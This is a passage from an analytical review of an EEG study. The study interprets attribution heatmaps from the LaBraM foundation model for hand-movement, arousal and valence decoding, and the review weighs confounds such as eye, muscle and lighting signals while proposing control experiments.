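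If no electrode stood out, about three of 64 tests would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported results. Roughly speaking, it multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by the p-value's rank, counting from the smallest. Electrode T9 had the 11th-smallest p-value, about 0.006, which becomes roughly 0.03 (0.006 × 64/11).

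Eleven electrodes passed. Seven were on or near the forehead, including AF7, which had a median share of 4.7%, compared with 1.6% for an even split. The other four, F7, F5, F8 and T9, were at the sides. Runs with a larger share at FT7, near the left temple, tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.825, corrected p = 0.0098).

The tests support the description of the maps more strongly than the explanation. The 15 runs seem to be five from each version of LaBraM, and the frozen and from-scratch versions averaged only 50.2% and 51.0%. If so, most of the forehead highlights in the tests could come from models that had learned almost nothing that worked on new people. Such a model may highlight the forehead because blinks produce the largest voltages there, as a model with random weights would. Maps from random models and the trained models' accuracy on the training data would help distinguish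 this effect from a shortcut that failed to generalise.

The correlation at FT7 supports only half of the proposed explanation. It links success to the side of the head but does not link failure to the forehead. It may also mainly reflect the difference between the few runs that learned the task and the rest.

The p-values are uncertain because the shares are not independent. When one electrode's share rises, the combined share of the others has to fall. Neighbouring electrodes also record similar signals, so their shares often rise together, and several adjacent electrodes that pass the test may amount to a single finding. All the runs used the same recordings, so the tests measure how consistently retraining the model reproduces the maps, not whether the pattern would appear in new people.

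### Retraining without ten electrodes

The researchers next chose five electrodes on each side of the head that they suspected of helping the successful models: T9, T7, FT7, FC5 and C5 on the left, and their counterparts on the right. They trained 20 new models under each of three conditions:

| Electrodes available | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| Only the ten suspected electrodes | 63.5% | not reported |
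| All except those ten | 58.4% | 53.0% |

Removing the ten electrodes made a significant difference (p = 0.028). The median score fell by 20.6 percentage points but the mean by only 8.0, probably because runs tended either to succeed or to fail. With all the electrodes, a quarter of the runs scored below about 54.5% and another quarter above 76.7%. When results fall into two groups like this, a few more failed runs can change the median a lot.

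Some models also succeeded without the ten electrodes. The published mean and quartiles imply that the best five of the 20 runs without them still averaged at least 68%. The electrodes seem to make success more likely, but the task doesn't require them.

A larger problem is that the researchers did not run a control in which they removed two similar patches of electrodes elsewhere on the head and retrained the model, so part of the drop may come from having fewer inputs. Removing the forehead electrodes would also be informative, because if the explanation for the unsuccessful runs is right, this might help.

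Even a perfect control would show only that these ten electrode positions matter, not where their signals come from. The researchers call them "facial motor cortex electrodes", which suggests a source in the brain, but electrodes there also pick up sideways eye movements and jaw tension. Activity from the hand area of the motor cortex can also reach them through the skull and scalp.

A test by Širca and colleagues, who used the same dataset but with four kinds of imagined movement, complicates the explanation further. Setting the central electrodes and their neighbours to zero lowered LaBraM's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, although this region included six of the ten electrodes mentioned above. Setting a region at the forehead and the back of the head to zero lowered it by 8.3 points. They attribute this drop to eye movements, but because the region included the back of the head, the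 model could also have used the visual response to the marker. Their LaBraM averaged 52.6%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so whatever signal it used in that region apparently carried over to new people, unlike the forehead signals that Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues blame for failure.

### Arousal

For arousal, the maps repeatedly highlighted electrode P6, on the right towards the back of the head, which earlier research had linked to arousal. They also highlighted the central cluster discussed earlier (C2, Cz, FC2 and CP2), which could reflect either thumb movements or a readiness to move. The researchers connect this cluster with the readiness potential, a change in voltage before a voluntary movement.

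The electrode tests supported both patterns. Fifteen of the 60 electrodes in this analysis passed, including CPz, which extended the central cluster, and three electrodes next to P6. The tests also found a left temporo-parietal cluster (C5, CP5 and TP7). The researchers had not noticed it, although TP7 had a median share of 3.5%, the same as P6 and Cz, which they had named by eye. This is a good reason to test every electrode instead of only the ones that caught someone's attention.

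The new cluster can also be read in several ways. C5 and CP5 could plausibly reflect thumb movements in anyone who held the touchpad in the right hand. If they do, the central cluster is more likely to reflect something else, which would support the researchers' case. TP7 also appeared in the valence maps, so it may reflect something common to both tasks, such as jaw tension.

The greatest weakness is accuracy: the fine-tuned LaBraM was right about 55% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, and CSP-LDA did just as well. Most of what changes the model's output therefore has little to do with arousal, but a heatmap shows what influenced the output whether or not that output is correct. A signal could appear in all 15 runs because it reliably influences the model, even if it is unrelated to how excited people were.

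The fixed test set contained only eight people. The researchers repeated the arousal experiment with every participant in a test group once, and the three versions of LaBraM still averaged between 54.9% and 55.9% accuracy, so the low accuracy is less likely to be due to an unlucky choice of test participants. Accuracy this low also means there is very little successful prediction for the maps to explain.

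The researchers argue against the thumb explanation on the grounds that the central cluster was missing from the valence maps. They ran the electrode tests on the arousal and movement maps but not on the valence maps, so they judged this absence by eye. A direct test would make their argument stronger.

The colours show that the central cluster and P6 had opposite signs, which would also happen if the model subtracted one signal from the other to cancel noise. In that case, the cluster could be a suppressor, useful to the model but unrelated to arousal. The researchers acknowledge that the electrode tests used absolute values and so could not check the signs.

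They hope that foundation models trained on large amounts of EEG will reveal relationships that researchers have overlooked. Here, the version trained from scratch did slightly better than the pretrained ones, so there is no sign that pretraining helped. Information inside a pretrained model may also have little influence on its answers. In *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a frozen LaBraM, then shuffled the codes that tell LaBraM where each electrode is. The internal activity changed by about 80% of its original size, but accuracy on four kinds of imagined movement fell by only 1.2 points, from 35.4%. However, the classifier had little accuracy to lose, since guessing gives 25%, and it may have recognised the electrodes by their order.

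### Valence

The valence maps consistently highlighted T7 and TP7 on the left side of the head and, less consistently, PO7, O1, O2 and PO8 towards the back. T7 matches an earlier study of emotions, but the locations at the back do not match known signs of valence. Face and neck muscles are another possible source of the highlighted signals.

A third explanation is that the model may be responding to brightness, since some of the unpleasant scenes were dimly lit. If brightness differed systematically between pleasant and unpleasant scenes, the electrodes over the visual cortex could help the model recognise the lighting. The signal would come from the brain rather than from muscles, but it would still be a shortcut because it would reflect lighting instead of emotion.

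LaBraM may be poor at distinguishing brain patterns from other changes in the signal. Avramidis and colleagues trained a seizure classifier on a frozen LaBraM and added artificial signals to recordings without seizures. A rhythm resembling a seizure raised the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.131 on average, and a spike-and-wave pattern by 0.055. But random noise of the same strength raised it by 0.115. Muscle tension also adds strong, irregular activity, so this result makes the muscle explanation for valence more plausible, although the task and model version were different.

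Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues write that whether the model uses brain signals or artefacts "cannot be determined from attributions alone". They say that inspecting heatmaps by eye introduces subjective bias, including in their own work. They also point to the need for expert knowledge and expect that verifying a model will continue to require a lot of research. Having people describe the patterns without knowing the task would reduce the subjective bias, but it would not identify the source of the voltages.

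### Checks that would separate the remaining readings

For the hand movements, two tests from the previous section would help: removing separately measured eye signals, and giving spoken instructions without a marker. If only the second ruins the accuracy, attention or the visual response is a more likely explanation than eye voltages. The table lists experiments for the other two unresolved tasks:

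| Task | Check | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Use only windows in which the thumb stayed still | If the central cluster and the accuracy remain, thumb movements are a poor explanation |
| Arousal | Shuffle the labels within each person and retrain | If the cluster remains, it is not evidence of a link to arousal |
| Valence | Record muscle activity in the face and neck | If valence is predictable only when muscle activity differs, muscles are the likely source |
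| Valence | Show pleasant and unpleasant scenes of equal brightness | If the highlights at the back disappear, lighting is the likely cause |

Researchers could begin some of this work with the existing recordings. The virtual-reality study also tracked people's eyes and heads, so researchers could check whether the valence model's predictions change when someone turns their head. The touchpad ratings show roughly when the thumb moved. However, the study's researchers filled in the values for moments when people had lifted their thumb, so a test of the thumb explanation should exclude those moments.

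An even simpler check, which requires no model, would be to compare signal strength at C2 between high and low arousal. If the signals do not differ in strength, timing or shape, the central cluster is more likely to be a suppressor or a quirk of the model than a sign of arousal.

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also propose converting the attributions to the frequency domain. For valence, relevance concentrated in the alpha band would suggest that the model relies on brain activity, while relevance spread across higher frequencies would suggest that it relies on muscle activity. Their recordings stop at 45 Hz, which leaves out much of the muscle activity, so new recordings with a wider frequency range would make this test more informative.
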